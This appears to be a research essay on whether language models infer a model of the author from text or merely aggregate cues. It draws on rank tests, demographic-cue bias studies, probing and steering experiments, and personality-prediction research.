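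Even a clear success would not show that an animal thinks about what others see. Kano and colleagues acknowledge that the apes might have learned only that the barrier blocks a line of sight, then applied a rule they already had about how people behave when something blocks their view. Andrews suggests that an animal might learn that it can't do things while wearing opaque goggles and expect the same of others, without thinking about seeing.

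An experimenter can give a language model an arbitrary new cue. The prompt might say that a chat service puts a small triangle beside messages from accounts on which a parent must approve purchases. The model has no stored link between that triangle and film recommendations. If the triangle changes all twelve responses in the same proportions as slang and homework do, separate links from familiar cues can't explain the result. In a control prompt, the triangle would mark messages sent from a laptop. The model might produce the same result by translating the triangle into the word "child" and using associations with that word, but "child" would then serve as a shared estimate.

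### A table of effects

The idea of a shared estimate also makes a numerical prediction. Let aᵢ be the amount by which cue i changes the estimate, and bⱼ the amount by which one unit of the estimate changes the log-odds of response j. If the estimate carries all of the influence, the effect of the cue on the response is

Eᵢⱼ = aᵢ · bⱼ

Each row in the table of effects is then a multiple of every other row. A table with this property has rank one.

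Here is an invented example. Slang raises the estimate that a user is a teenager by 1, mentioning homework raises it by 2, and mentioning a mortgage lowers it by 3. The values of b for the three responses are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.6. The experimenter sees only the effects, and hasn't yet measured the last one:

| Cue | Recommends an animated film | Defines a technical term | Suggests asking a parent |
|---|---|---|---|
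| Slang | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Homework | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Mortgage | −1.2 | −0.9 | ? |

The mortgage has −3 times the effect of slang on the first two responses. If a single estimate of the author produces all the effects, the missing effect must be −3 × 0.6 = −1.8. The homework row gives the same result, −1.5 × 1.2 = −1.8. With 120 separate links, the missing effect could be any number. A measured effect of −0.2 would therefore mean that something besides a single estimate was at work.

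Social scientists have a standard model for this situation, in which several observed causes affect one hidden variable that shows up in several observed measures. *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research* gives its two equations:

η = γ′x + ζ

y = Λη + ε

Here x contains the cues, η is the hidden estimate and y contains the responses. The a's are in γ, the b's are in Λ, and ζ and ε are error terms. Substituting the first equation into the second gives y = Λγ′x plus error. Λγ′ is the table of effects, with responses as rows, and it always has rank one.

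If two traits matter, such as age and education, each contributes its own product, and the effects are aᵢbⱼ + cᵢdⱼ. That table has rank two or less, and k traits give rank k or less. The prediction gets weaker as k grows. A table with ten cues and twelve responses has 120 cells, and a table of rank k has k(22 − k) numbers that can vary freely. That is 21 for one trait (not 22, because doubling every a and halving every b leaves the table unchanged), 40 for two and 57 for three. For ten traits, all 120 can vary freely, so a claim that the model tracks ten traits doesn't constrain this table.

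Measured tables never have exactly rank one, because every effect includes some noise. The experimenter can hide a tenth of the cells, fit tables of rank one, two, three and so on to the rest, and see which rank best predicts the hidden cells. Rerunning the same prompts shows how much error to expect from noise alone.

The relationship between an estimate and a response may also be curved. A chatbot might suggest asking a parent only when the estimated probability that the user is a child is very high, but start recommending animated films at a much lower probability. The rows would then not be exact multiples of one another, even if both responses depended on the same estimate. Researchers can still test for a single estimate by plotting one response against the other for many different texts, because the points should then fall on one curve, whatever its shape.

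### Classifiers that pass the rank test

A small linear neural network can pass this test exactly. Suppose it has ten inputs, one hidden unit and twelve outputs. The weights into the hidden unit are the a's and the weights out of it are the b's, so its table has rank one. With three hidden units, the rank is at most three. Such a network summarizes the text in a few numbers, but nothing in it explains why the author wrote that way.

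Twelve linear classifiers that share nothing can also pass this test. Suppose that in the training data, slang and homework are associated with liking animated films or needing a term defined only because of age. The best weights for every response are then proportional to how much each cue reveals about age, and twelve classifiers trained separately on enough data would all learn those proportions. The table would have rank one because of how people differ, even though the 120 links are separate. This is the same logical problem as before, since a table of answers alone can't show whether the answers have a common source inside the model.

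A nuisance factor could also produce the pattern. If the experimenter's edits make some messages longer, and longer messages make all twelve responses more detailed, the one variable behind the table may be length rather than an estimate of the author. The experimenter can test for this with control edits that add neutral words.

Failing the test is more informative than passing it. If it takes many factors to explain the table, that would rule out the claim that one estimate of age explains the answers, but not a person model, which covers much more than age. A mention of a mortgage may also affect a response directly because of its topic, so the twelve responses should be about topics unrelated to the cues.

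### Holding the inferred trait fixed

If slang affects film recommendations only by changing the estimate of the author's age, it should stop affecting them when that estimate is held fixed. Statisticians say that the estimate screens off the slang from the recommendations.

Andrews discusses a related test that the philosopher Elliott Sober proposed for chimpanzees. It combines the opaque tunnel with the quiet door. If a chimpanzee thinks about what a competitor will notice, then choosing the tunnel should make it more likely to choose the quiet door soon afterward, even when the situation is the same. If it follows two unconnected rules instead, the choices should not be correlated in this way. Andrews replies that the idea of detection would connect the two choices just as well.

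Sober's version doesn't transfer easily to a language model. Given the same prompt, the model does essentially the same calculation before it starts answering, and only the sampling of words varies. Asking both questions in one session would correlate the answers for an uninteresting reason, because the first answer becomes part of the input for the second.

Fixing the trait is more practical. The experimenter adds "I'm 15" to a message with slang and to the same message without slang. In the invented table, slang alone raises the log-odds of an animated film by 0.4. If slang acts through the estimate of age, its effect should be close to zero once the user has stated his age. If the effect is still 0.3, most of the influence doesn't depend on that estimate. It might come from a direct link between slang and the answer, or from another trait that slang suggests, such as a relaxed mood.

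The experimenter could also ask the model for the user's age and control for the answer statistically, but that answer measures the model's estimate with some error. Suppose slang has its effect entirely through the estimate, but among texts with the same amount of slang, 20% of the variation in the measured estimate is error. In a linear model, slang will keep 20% of its original effect after this control is added. An experimenter who didn't allow for the error would wrongly report that slang also has a direct effect.

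### Four ways to signal race

*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) reports data relevant to both tests. The researchers gave 14.8 million prompts to GPT-5.2 and two small open models, LLaMA-3.1 8B and OLMo2-7B. In the prompts, users asked whether to see a doctor, what salary to request, or whether someone had treated them illegally. The right answer never depended on the user's race or gender.

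The prompts signaled race in four ways: a first name, African American English, an earlier conversation by a real Black or White user, or an explicit label such as "User is a Black male". For each cue, the researchers recorded how far the answer to every prompt moved from the answer without a cue, and then correlated these shifts across prompts. If race carried all the influence, cues for the same race should have proportional shifts and a correlation near 1. These are the averages:

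| Comparison | Correlation of shifts |
|---|---|
| Same race, names from different lists | .99 |
| Same race, conversations from different collections | .92 |
| Same race, names and explicit labels | .84 |
| Same race, conversations and other cue types | .70 |
| Same race, dialect and other cue types | .49 |
| Black and White, same cue type | .98 |

Noise can't explain the low values, since different lists of names agree almost perfectly. The models were therefore not answering from a single estimate of race drawn from all four cues. In the last row, a Black name and a White name shifted the answers in nearly the same way, so most of the shift came from having a name in the prompt at all. That makes the .84 hard to interpret, because the names and the labels both appeared in a line marked as the chatbot's memory, and this shared format may have produced much of the agreement.

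Conclusions about bias also depended on the cue. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, the results favored Black users with at least one cue and White users with another, with confidence intervals that didn't overlap.

Tonneau and colleagues then asked the models to infer the user's race from the same prompts. Explicit labels led LLaMA and GPT-5.2 to answer "Black" more than 99% of the time. Dialect led LLaMA to that answer 14.5% of the time and GPT-5.2 9.7% of the time, and earlier conversations did so less than 2% of the time. In a regression that included both, the race the model inferred predicted its advice better than the race the cue was meant to signal. Inferred race was a significant predictor in seven of the nine combinations. For GPT-5.2's salary advice, inferred race was associated with a difference of $1,239, compared with $238 for cued race.

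This seems to support an intermediate estimate, and it explains part of the inconsistency, because a cue the model doesn't connect with race can't have much effect through race. But the inferred race is only another answer to the same prompt, so some feature of the wording could have influenced the inference and the advice separately. Tonneau and colleagues warn that such answers aren't direct evidence of what the model represents. Inferred race also had no detectable effect on GPT-5.2's medical or legal advice.

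OLMo gives the clearest evidence against screening off. Its stated inference stayed constant, never identifying a user as Black from African American English, yet dialect changed its advice more than it changed any other model's. The prompt's estimated reading difficulty predicted the advice in all nine combinations, so some of dialect's effect probably came from simpler or unfamiliar wording.

I think the two findings are consistent if a model's estimate of the author's race has some influence on its answers and the wording has a good deal of separate influence. They are strong evidence against race being the only intermediate variable. They are weaker evidence against a model of the author, because a reader may infer class, region or formality from dialect but not from the label "Black". To test for a shared estimate of race more directly, an experimenter could subtract the shift for White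 names from the shift for Black names, do the same for the labels, and correlate the differences. The subtraction would remove the effect of the format, but the remaining differences may be small enough for noise to distort the correlation.

### Reading and changing an internal estimate

Researchers can look for the estimate of the author inside a language model and change it while leaving the text the same, which nobody can do with chimpanzees.

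Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) did this with LLaMa2Chat-13B, an older open chatbot from Meta, in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*. They needed conversations with users whose age, gender, education and socioeconomic status were known. No suitable collection existed, so they had GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2Chat write 13,900 conversations with imaginary users, for example by asking for one in which the user is male.

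To train the reading probes, the researchers added the beginning of a sentence, "I think the gender of this user is", to each conversation and used the model's activations at the end of that text. They trained the control probes on the activations at the end of the user's last message, just before the model starts its answer.

They then steered the model along a probe's direction in ten layers while it wrote a response. For each trait, they asked it 30 questions whose answers might depend on that trait, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. The model answered each question twice, once steered toward each of two contrasting groups. GPT-4 then judged which answer went with which group, where guessing would be right half the time.

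| Measure | Age | Gender | Education | Socioeconomic status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading probes, accuracy | 98% | 94% | 96% | 97% |
| Control probes, accuracy | 96% | 91% | 93% | 95% |
| Reading probes, steering success | 90% | 80% | 87% | 93% |
| Control probes, steering success | 100% | 93% | 100% | 97% |

The accuracy figures show that the activations contain information about the imaginary users, but a model may not use such information, as Laubrock found. Steering adds evidence of a causal effect, because the user's message stays the same and any change in the answer must come from the altered activations. The results also show that a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to what the model uses, since the reading probes were slightly more accurate for every trait but steered less well.

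Steering the chatbot also had some unexpected effects. It had mentioned both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but when Chen and colleagues steered it toward low socioeconomic status, it said there were no direct flights. One participant in a user study asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives and got an eight-day one after changing the same setting. If the chatbot relied on separate links from words to responses, there would be no obvious reason for one internal change to affect its answers about flights, holidays and other topics.

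After six messages, the probes were right about the age, gender and education of the user study's 19 participants 78% of the time on average. Always answering "adult, female, college" would have scored 86%, because all 19 had degrees, 11 were women, and probably all were in the "adult" category, which covers ages 18 to 64. The probes' mistakes are more informative than their accuracy. The gender probe classified one man as a woman, and the chatbot suggested dresses to him, so the probe's reading matched the chatbot's behavior even though it was wrong about the user.

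Later studies extended the method. Neplenbroek and colleagues reused the sentence "I think the gender of this user is" and added a category for users who had revealed nothing. Their probes reached 100% accuracy on introductions, but many of those introductions stated the trait outright. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) covers 13 attributes in three newer open models. Its method compresses a model's activations into one "user vector", from which probes recover the attributes almost as well as from the full activations. The study also compares steering with a random baseline, which matters because a large enough push in any direction will change what a model writes. However, one vector can hold 13 unrelated numbers, so it isn't necessarily a single estimate of the user.

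Yan and colleagues measure the difference that an unstated cue makes inside the model, without training a probe on labels. They test whether the size of this difference tracks the change in the model's behavior, and whether differences combine when several cues occur together. They also test whether removing the direction of the difference suppresses the change in behavior, which is a screening-off test carried out inside the model.

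All of this work concerns chatbots and their users. Hiebert (2026), in *Inferred Author Gender as a Variable Affecting LLM Behaviour*, a thesis at the University of Waterloo, examined GPT-2, an early model that only continues text. Hiebert used a zero-shot prompt to show that GPT-2 had learned to estimate an author's gender in some contexts, and traced these estimates to stereotypical associations with both style and content. Hiebert then changed the internal gender information along the direction of a linear probe. The results suggest that this information influences what GPT-2 writes, and that some of the influence follows gender stereotypes. So even a small model with no chatbot training seems to have an internal variable for author gender that affects its output. Such a variable looks like an ordinary product of learning to predict text, and much less than a full model of a person.

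### Why a steerable direction may hold only a stereotype

Stereotypes could have entered Chen and colleagues' experiment at every stage. A language model asked to invent a conversation with a male user will probably have him ask about stereotypically male topics. A probe trained on such conversations may learn a direction for those topics. Adding that direction makes the chatbot's answers more stereotypically masculine, and GPT-4 then classifies them as the answers for a man. Every steering test could succeed even if the direction represented masculine content rather than anything about the user.

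The steered emoji example in *What gives you away* has the same weakness, because a direction that makes a reply less reassuring might not represent the user at all.

Asking about somebody else, as in the earlier example of the man's sister, would help separate the two possibilities. After steering toward "female", the experimenter asks what the user should wear to a wedding and then what the user's brother should wear. Only the first answer should change if the steering alters an estimate of the user's gender, whereas both would shift toward dresses if it promotes feminine content in general. The experimenter could also steer one trait and read the others. Chen and colleagues assumed that the four traits were independent, but steering toward low socioeconomic status may also lower the estimate of education.

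Steering can also help test whether the cues in the table of effects act through one shared variable. In the invented example, one unit of the estimate changes the three responses by 0.4, 0.3 and 0.6. If the experimenter has found the variable that the cues act on, steering it by two units should change the responses by 0.8, 0.6 and 1.2. Holding it fixed should remove the effects of slang, homework and the mortgage together. Twelve separate classifiers would fail this test even if their table had rank one, because they have no common variable to hold fixed.

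A classifier with one hidden unit would still pass, since an experimenter can steer that unit and hold it fixed too. The experimenter can then give the model a reason to discard its estimate. Suppose a user's messages contain slang and a mention of homework, which together raise the estimate by 3. The user then explains that his little brother typed those messages. The estimate should fall by 3, and all three responses should return to where they started. If the messages had contained only slang, which raises the estimate by 1, the same explanation should lower it by 1. A hidden unit with fixed weights must respond to the explanation by the same amount in both cases. A flexible cue combiner could learn to cancel the effect of earlier cues if its training data included enough explanations of this kind.

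## Predicting behavior the text does not show

The 17-year-old's exam answer doesn't reveal whether he hands in his homework on time. A reader who has inferred only his age can fall back on what 17-year-olds usually do. A reader with a good model of him might do better, perhaps by noticing that he bothered with an optional question. To find out whether a language model can do this, an experimenter can have it predict what authors did elsewhere and check the predictions against records:

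1. Collect one text from each of several hundred people, along with a record of something they did at another time, such as how many assignments they handed in on time. Leave out anyone whose text mentions it.
2. Have the language model write a short description of each author and score the author on a few traits.
3. Freeze the description. In a new session, show the model the description without the text and ask what the author did.
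4. Using half of the people, train a linear classifier (or a linear regression, if the outcome is a number) to predict the conduct directly from the words in the texts.
5. Train a second one on the same people, giving it only the trait scores from step 2.
6. Compare all three sets of predictions for the other half.

Without the freeze, the model could go back to the text and use different cues for each question, so success would be weak evidence of a shared estimate of the author. The description also shouldn't include quotations from the text, because they would carry the cues into the new session.

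The word-based regression shows how much of the behavior a weighted sum can predict. It has an advantage over the language model because it learns from labeled examples of the outcome. The trait-based regression is the more important comparison because weak-cue aggregation can produce trait scores. If the language model predicts no better than a regression on those scores, its description of the author adds nothing to the prediction beyond the scores.

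### Predictive and incremental validity

Predictive validity is how well a score predicts something that researchers measure separately, usually later. They often report it as a correlation, r, whose square is the share of the variance in the outcome that the score explains. Incremental validity is the gain in explained variance from adding a new score to the ones already available. For an old predictor 1 and a new predictor 2, the two together explain

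R² = (r₁² + r₂² − 2r₁r₂r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²)

where r₁ and r₂ are their correlations with the outcome and r₁₂ is their correlation with each other. The gain is R² − r₁².

Suppose the word-based regression's predictions correlate .40 with the number of assignments handed in on time, and so explain 16% of the variance. The table shows what a language model's predictions would add in three invented cases:

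| Model's correlation with the outcome | Model's correlation with the regression | Variance explained by both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| .40 | .64 | 19.5% | 3.5 points |
| .40 | .90 | 16.8% | 0.8 points |
| .30 | .75 | 16.0% | none |

In the last row, the language model has some predictive validity but no incremental validity. Its correlation of .30 is exactly what its overlap with the regression would produce (.40 × .75). Detecting small gains also requires many people. An experimenter needs about 180 people in the first case and nearly 800 in the second to have an 80% chance of finding the gain at the usual 5% level.

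Even a clear gain can come simply from combining two noisy measures of the same trait. Suppose conscientiousness correlates .50 with handing in assignments, and the regression and the language model each produce a score that correlates .80 with conscientiousness, with unrelated errors. Both scores then correlate .40 with the outcome and .64 with each other, as in the first row, and combining them produces the gain of 3.5 points. A second word-based classifier with different features might add as much, so the experimenter should train one to check.

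### What a weighted sum of Facebook Likes can predict

Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell (2015) showed that a method with no model of a person can have higher predictive validity than a friend's ratings. They trained a linear regression to predict people's Big Five scores from the pages they had "liked" on Facebook. Its scores correlated .56 on average with the people's own questionnaire answers, compared with .49 for ratings by a friend. They then used both sets of scores to predict 13 other measures, including substance use, political attitudes and physical health. The scores from Likes did better on 12 of them.

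The friends surely had models of the people they were rating, while the regression had only a list of weights. So a language model could predict life outcomes from text better than an author's friends do and still only be adding up cues. The comparison somewhat disadvantaged the friends, because their ten-item questionnaire limited how much of their knowledge the ratings could capture.

For a few outcomes, the scores from Likes predicted the outcome better than people's own answers to the personality questionnaire did. One possible reason is that these scores also reflect the topics of the liked pages. If liking pages about parties raises someone's extraversion score, that score may predict drinking better than extraversion itself does. Trait scores that a language model infers from text could reflect the text's topic in the same way, so step 1 leaves out texts that mention the outcome.

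### Spoken thoughts and video diaries

*Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text* (Wright, Ringwald and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence that language models can predict conduct. Seven commercial models scored the Big Five traits of just over 160 people, in two samples, from what they had said in daily video diaries or while voicing whatever came to mind. The models' scores agreed with self-reports about as well as, or better than, several established benchmarks, including the agreement between people's self-ratings and ratings by others. Averaging the seven models gave the best agreement, as we'd expect when judges' errors are partly unrelated, whatever method the judges use.

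The scores also predicted daily behavior and mental health. According to *Say what's on your mind, and AI can tell*, a University of Michigan press release about the study, the outcomes included emotions, stress, social behavior and whether people had received a diagnosis or sought treatment. The study didn't test whether AI understands people better than their close friends and family do, as the release notes after opening with the suggestion that it may. The comparison used figures from other research on other people. With 160 people, an observed correlation of .40 would have a 95% interval from .26 to .52, so a modest lead over a published benchmark could easily be noise.

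It's also unclear how much of the predicted behavior was absent from the text. If someone describing their day in a video diary mentions dinner with friends, a model can predict that they were sociable that day without a theory of personality. Someone who mentions a therapist has probably sought treatment. A stricter analysis would infer traits from the first week's diaries, predict behavior in the second week, and leave out anyone who had already mentioned the outcome.

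### Interviews and a hiring chatbot

Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025) found much weaker agreement with self-reports in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, which used interviews with 518 adults, including firefighters, students and people with multiple sclerosis. The best model, GPT-4.1 mini, reached a correlation of .25 for conscientiousness, and no model exceeded .15 on any other trait. GPT-4o mini's scores hardly changed when the researchers repeated the task three times, which shows that a model's scores can be consistent without being accurate.

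Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models*, went back to these interviews with GPT-5 mini. They also trained linear regressions on embeddings of the transcripts, and fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini on 80% of the participants. These are the correlations with self-reports, using the strongest embedding model and the average of two fine-tuning runs:

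| Trait | GPT-5 mini, zero-shot | Linear regression on embeddings | GPT-4.1 mini, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | −.03 | .06 | −.11 |
| Conscientiousness | .16 | .57 | .70 |
| Extraversion | −.09 | .25 | .28 |
| Agreeableness | .07 | .53 | .63 |
| Neuroticism | −.03 | .25 | .41 |

The transcripts contained a good deal of information that the regression picked up but GPT-5 mini's answers didn't reflect. Laubrock saw the same gap between available cues and models' answers in texts written by humans and AI systems.

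But the highest figures look too high. The conscientiousness questionnaire had only two items and a reliability of .69, so a perfect measure of the trait would correlate with it at no more than about √.69 = .83. The better fine-tuning run reached .72, which implies a correlation of about .86 with the trait itself. A correlation that high would be surprising from an interview of some 3,000 words, given that Facebook friends' ratings correlated with self-reports at .49.

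The participants came from five studies that asked different questions, and I suspect this affected the results. If firefighters and students differed in average conscientiousness, a system could do well just by recognizing which study a transcript came from. It would need few examples to learn this. With a smaller embedding model, the regression reached .58 for conscientiousness after training on 82 interviews but only .48 after training on all 414. Zhu and colleagues suggest that they may not have tuned the regression well enough. The result may also depend on who was in the test set. For example, *Evaluating LLM Alignment on Personality Inference from Real-World Interview Data* analyzed the same interviews earlier, and none of its methods exceeded .26, including a regression on the same smaller embeddings. Correlations within each of the five groups would show whether the systems can distinguish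 between people in the same study.

The difference from Wright and colleagues' results may come partly from the questions people answered, since spontaneous thoughts could reveal more about personality than answers about coping with stress. In *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Chawota, Speer and colleagues (2026) found that writing prompts designed to bring out a particular trait worked better than generic ones because people included more information relevant to the trait. In their large sample, every scoring method had some validity, but zero-shot scores had the least and fine-tuned scores the most.

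*Comparing chatbots to psychometric tests in hiring* (Dukanovic and Krpan, 2025) comes closer to testing incremental validity. In Serbia and Montenegro, 159 job candidates and other professionals completed a personality questionnaire and then answered at least 15 questions from a chatbot based on GPT-4. The chatbot's scores correlated about .45 with the questionnaire for extraversion and conscientiousness, but hardly at all for neuroticism. They didn't detectably predict people's education or job level. Adding all five chatbot scores to a model that already included the questionnaire scores improved the prediction of job level by a chi-square of 1.03, whereas five useless scores would improve it by 5 on average.

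Neither the chatbot's scores nor the questionnaire detectably predicted job level, so there may have been little relationship between personality and job level to detect. The questionnaire's conscientiousness score did help predict education, while the chatbot's scores did not. Education and job level are also facts about people's past and present, not their later conduct. Dukanovic and Krpan cite an earlier study of undergraduates in which adding scores inferred from chatbot conversations to questionnaires improved predictions of grades and of peers' ratings of how well the students had adjusted to college.

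### From five traits to nine other questionnaires

An experimenter can also leave out the text and test only the step from traits to further predictions. In *From Five Dimensions to Many*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) gave language models a person's 20 answers to a Big Five questionnaire and asked them to fill in nine other questionnaires as that person would. These covered subjects such as stress, coping and self-compassion. The researchers had real answers to all ten questionnaires from 816 people in China.

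They mainly tested whether the models reproduced the relationships between the scales, by comparing how strongly the scales correlated with one another in the models' answers and in the people's answers. The models' correlations tracked the human ones closely, with an R² above .88, but were exaggerated. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the slope was 1.42, so where the human correlation was .30, the model's was typically around .43.

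Any rule that predicts scales from a few traits will exaggerate the correlations between the scales, because it leaves out everything about people that the traits don't determine. Suppose stress and anxiety each correlate .60 with neuroticism, and a fixed rule predicts both from neuroticism alone. Its two predictions are then multiples of the same number, so they correlate perfectly with each other. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models have "genuine psychological reasoning capabilities" and that they exaggerate correlations because they filter out the noise in people's answers, but a fixed rule is a simpler way to get both results.

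Noise explains only part of the exaggeration. Internal consistency, which measures how well items on the same scale agree, averaged .87 for the models' answers and .75 for the people's. If this were the only difference, correlations among the nine questionnaires should have been about .87 / .75 = 1.16 times as large in the models' answers as in the people's. They were 1.41 times as large. The researchers also showed that adding random noise to a baseline model's predictions reduced the exaggeration, but noise would also reduce exaggeration in a fixed rule's predictions.

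The rule would need to know how traits correlate with other scales, and language models do know a lot about this. In *AI can outperform humans in predicting correlations between personality items*, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus estimated the correlations between pairs of questionnaire items better than most laypeople and most academic experts. A model with that knowledge could apply a simple formula. If the five traits are independent and every score is in standard deviations from the average, the best linear prediction is

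predicted score = r₁z₁ + r₂z₂ + … + r₅z₅

where each z is the person's score on a trait and each r is that trait's correlation with the target scale. Take someone who is 1.5 standard deviations above average in neuroticism, 1 below in extraversion and average otherwise. If stress correlates .50 with neuroticism and −.20 with extraversion, the formula predicts that this person's stress is 0.75 + 0.20 = 0.95 standard deviations above average. This is a weighted sum with weights from the literature.

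Two of the study's findings fit this explanation well. The models did almost as well as algorithms trained on the same data, including linear regression, so little of their performance needs a deeper explanation. The models' written reasoning also relied on the right traits but not on the right questions within each trait. The importance they gave to the five traits correlated .98 with the traits' importance in a regression fitted to people's real answers, but the correlation for the 20 individual questions was only .21. We'd expect this pattern if the models were using knowledge of published research, which mostly reports correlations for whole traits.

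Liu and colleagues showed that the language models weren't just matching questions by the similarity of their wording, because a program that did this performed much worse. The comparison doesn't rule out that the models used knowledge of how traits correlate, which is different from matching words.

Before answering, the models often wrote a short description of the person, such as "sensitive, prone to worry, imaginative, and relatively pessimistic". When the researchers replaced the 20 answers with this description, the pattern of correlations remained, and predictions for individuals got slightly worse. This is the freeze from step 3, and it shows that a few words can contain most of the information a model uses to fill in nine questionnaires.

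Predictions were best when the model was given both the description and the answers, which the researchers take as a sign that the description contains new, higher-order information. Because the model wrote the description from the same 20 answers, the description must help it use those answers, as working through a sum on paper helps someone who already has all the numbers, rather than give it new facts about the person.

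A direct test would be to ask the model for the correlation of each trait with each scale, put its estimates into the formula, and compare the formula's predictions with the model's own, person by person. If the formula did as well as the model, we wouldn't need psychological reasoning to explain the result. The researchers could also write a new questionnaire on a topic no study has covered, so that the model has no published correlations to draw on.

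### Simulating particular people

Some projects give a model far more information about each person. Park and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each, put each transcript in GPT-4o's prompt, and had the model answer surveys as that person would. On questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American opinion survey, the model matched about 69% of a person's answers. The participants matched about 81% of their own earlier answers when they retook the survey two weeks later. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a normalized accuracy of .85.

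That number should be compared with a baseline, because many survey answers are easy to guess. When the model was given only a person's age, gender, race and political views, its normalized accuracy was .71. With the two-hour interview, it was 14 points higher. Some of that gain may come from people stating or implying their survey answers during the interview, which covered their lives and opinions broadly. In the study's economic games, where participants made decisions about real money, the interviews had no detectable advantage over those four attributes.

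Later work with Twin-2K-500, a data set of about 500 answers from each of some 2,000 Americans, was less encouraging. In 2025, researchers built a "digital twin" of each person by prompting a language model with that person's earlier answers, then ran 19 new studies on both the people and their twins. Across 164 outcomes, the average correlation between a person's response and the twin's was about .2, which corresponds to about 4% of the variance. The detailed answers improved predictions of how people differed from one another, but did little to improve predictions of their exact responses.

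These models were weaker than those of late 2026, which may do better, but a better score still wouldn't show how the predictions were made. A twin could predict that someone will support a new tax because that person supported three similar taxes, without modeling why the person supports any of them.

### Testing written theories of how groups write

The frozen description of an author is a small theory in words, and researchers have tested such theories about whole groups. Caplan, Chakraborty and Goldwasser (2025), in *SPLITS! Flexible Sociocultural Linguistic Investigation at Scale*, collected 9.7 million Reddit posts by members of six groups, including teachers, Catholics and construction workers, and sorted them into 89 topics. They identified each group's members by how much people posted in forums that hardly anyone outside the group used.

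In an earlier version of the project, one language model wrote a theory of how two groups would discuss a topic, and a second model, Llama 3.1 70B, used the theory to match each set of posts to its group. When the topic was remote work, a weak model predicted that construction workers would use technical jargon, while a stronger one predicted that they would focus on the practical side of setting up a workspace. Llama matched the posts correctly 54.4% of the time with theories from two weaker models and 63.2% of the time with theories from two stronger ones. Since Llama did the matching in both cases, the stronger models' theories must have been more useful.

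The current version tests more specific hypotheses, each stating that one group uses certain words more than another group when discussing a given topic. Language models wrote more than 23,000 plausible-sounding hypotheses, and the posts supported about 2,300 of them. Obvious hypotheses were supported more often than surprising ones. Some of the unsupported hypotheses may contain a correct idea but a badly chosen list of words.

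A correct hypothesis of this form wouldn't favor a person model over cue aggregation, because a list of words that one group uses more than another is a list of cues. Such a list also doesn't distinguish one construction worker from another.

### Behavior that depends on trait and situation together

In all the studies above, a weighted sum of trait scores could in principle produce the successful predictions. It couldn't if the effect of a trait depended on the situation. Suppose two students both write carefully, and a model scores them as equally conscientious. One of them likes the subject and the other is afraid of the teacher. Here are some invented probabilities that they do their homework:

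| Student | Teacher checks homework | Nobody checks |
|---|---|---|
| Likes the subject | 95% | 90% |
| Fears the teacher | 95% | 40% |

When the checks stop, the log-odds fall by 0.75 for the first student and by 3.35 for the second. If the person and the situation each had a fixed weight, the two drops would be equal. A person model could predict the difference if the texts gave some sign of why each student works hard.

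A flexible cue combiner could learn this interaction from texts about teachers and homework, so the test needs an unfamiliar rule, like the fine for slang in the group chat. For example, an online course could add a point to a randomly chosen classmate's grade for each exercise a student completes. Students who work only for marks should do fewer exercises, while those who enjoy the subject or like helping others might carry on. Under a control rule, students would get their own points a day late, which should matter much less to everyone.

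The experimenter collects a text from each student before announcing either rule and has the model write a description of the student from it. The model then predicts, from the description alone, how many exercises the student will complete under each rule. The students work under both rules, some starting with one and some with the other. For each student, the experimenter subtracts the number of exercises completed under the new rule from the number under the control rule, does the same with the predictions, and correlates the two differences across students. The subtraction removes the effect of general diligence, which a trait score could have predicted.

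Having each student work under both rules also greatly reduces the number of students needed. With a separate group for each rule, detecting an interaction half as large as a trait's main effect would take about 16 times as many students as detecting the main effect.

Two further conditions would make a success easier to interpret. In one, the model receives the description of another student of the same age and gender with similar grades. If its predictions are just as good, they came from those shared details or from the rule itself. In the other, the model receives only the student's five trait scores. If its predictions are as good as with the full description, it can reason about how people with certain traits would react to a new rule, as the author-model explanation holds. But it may still have inferred those traits from the description by adding up weak cues.
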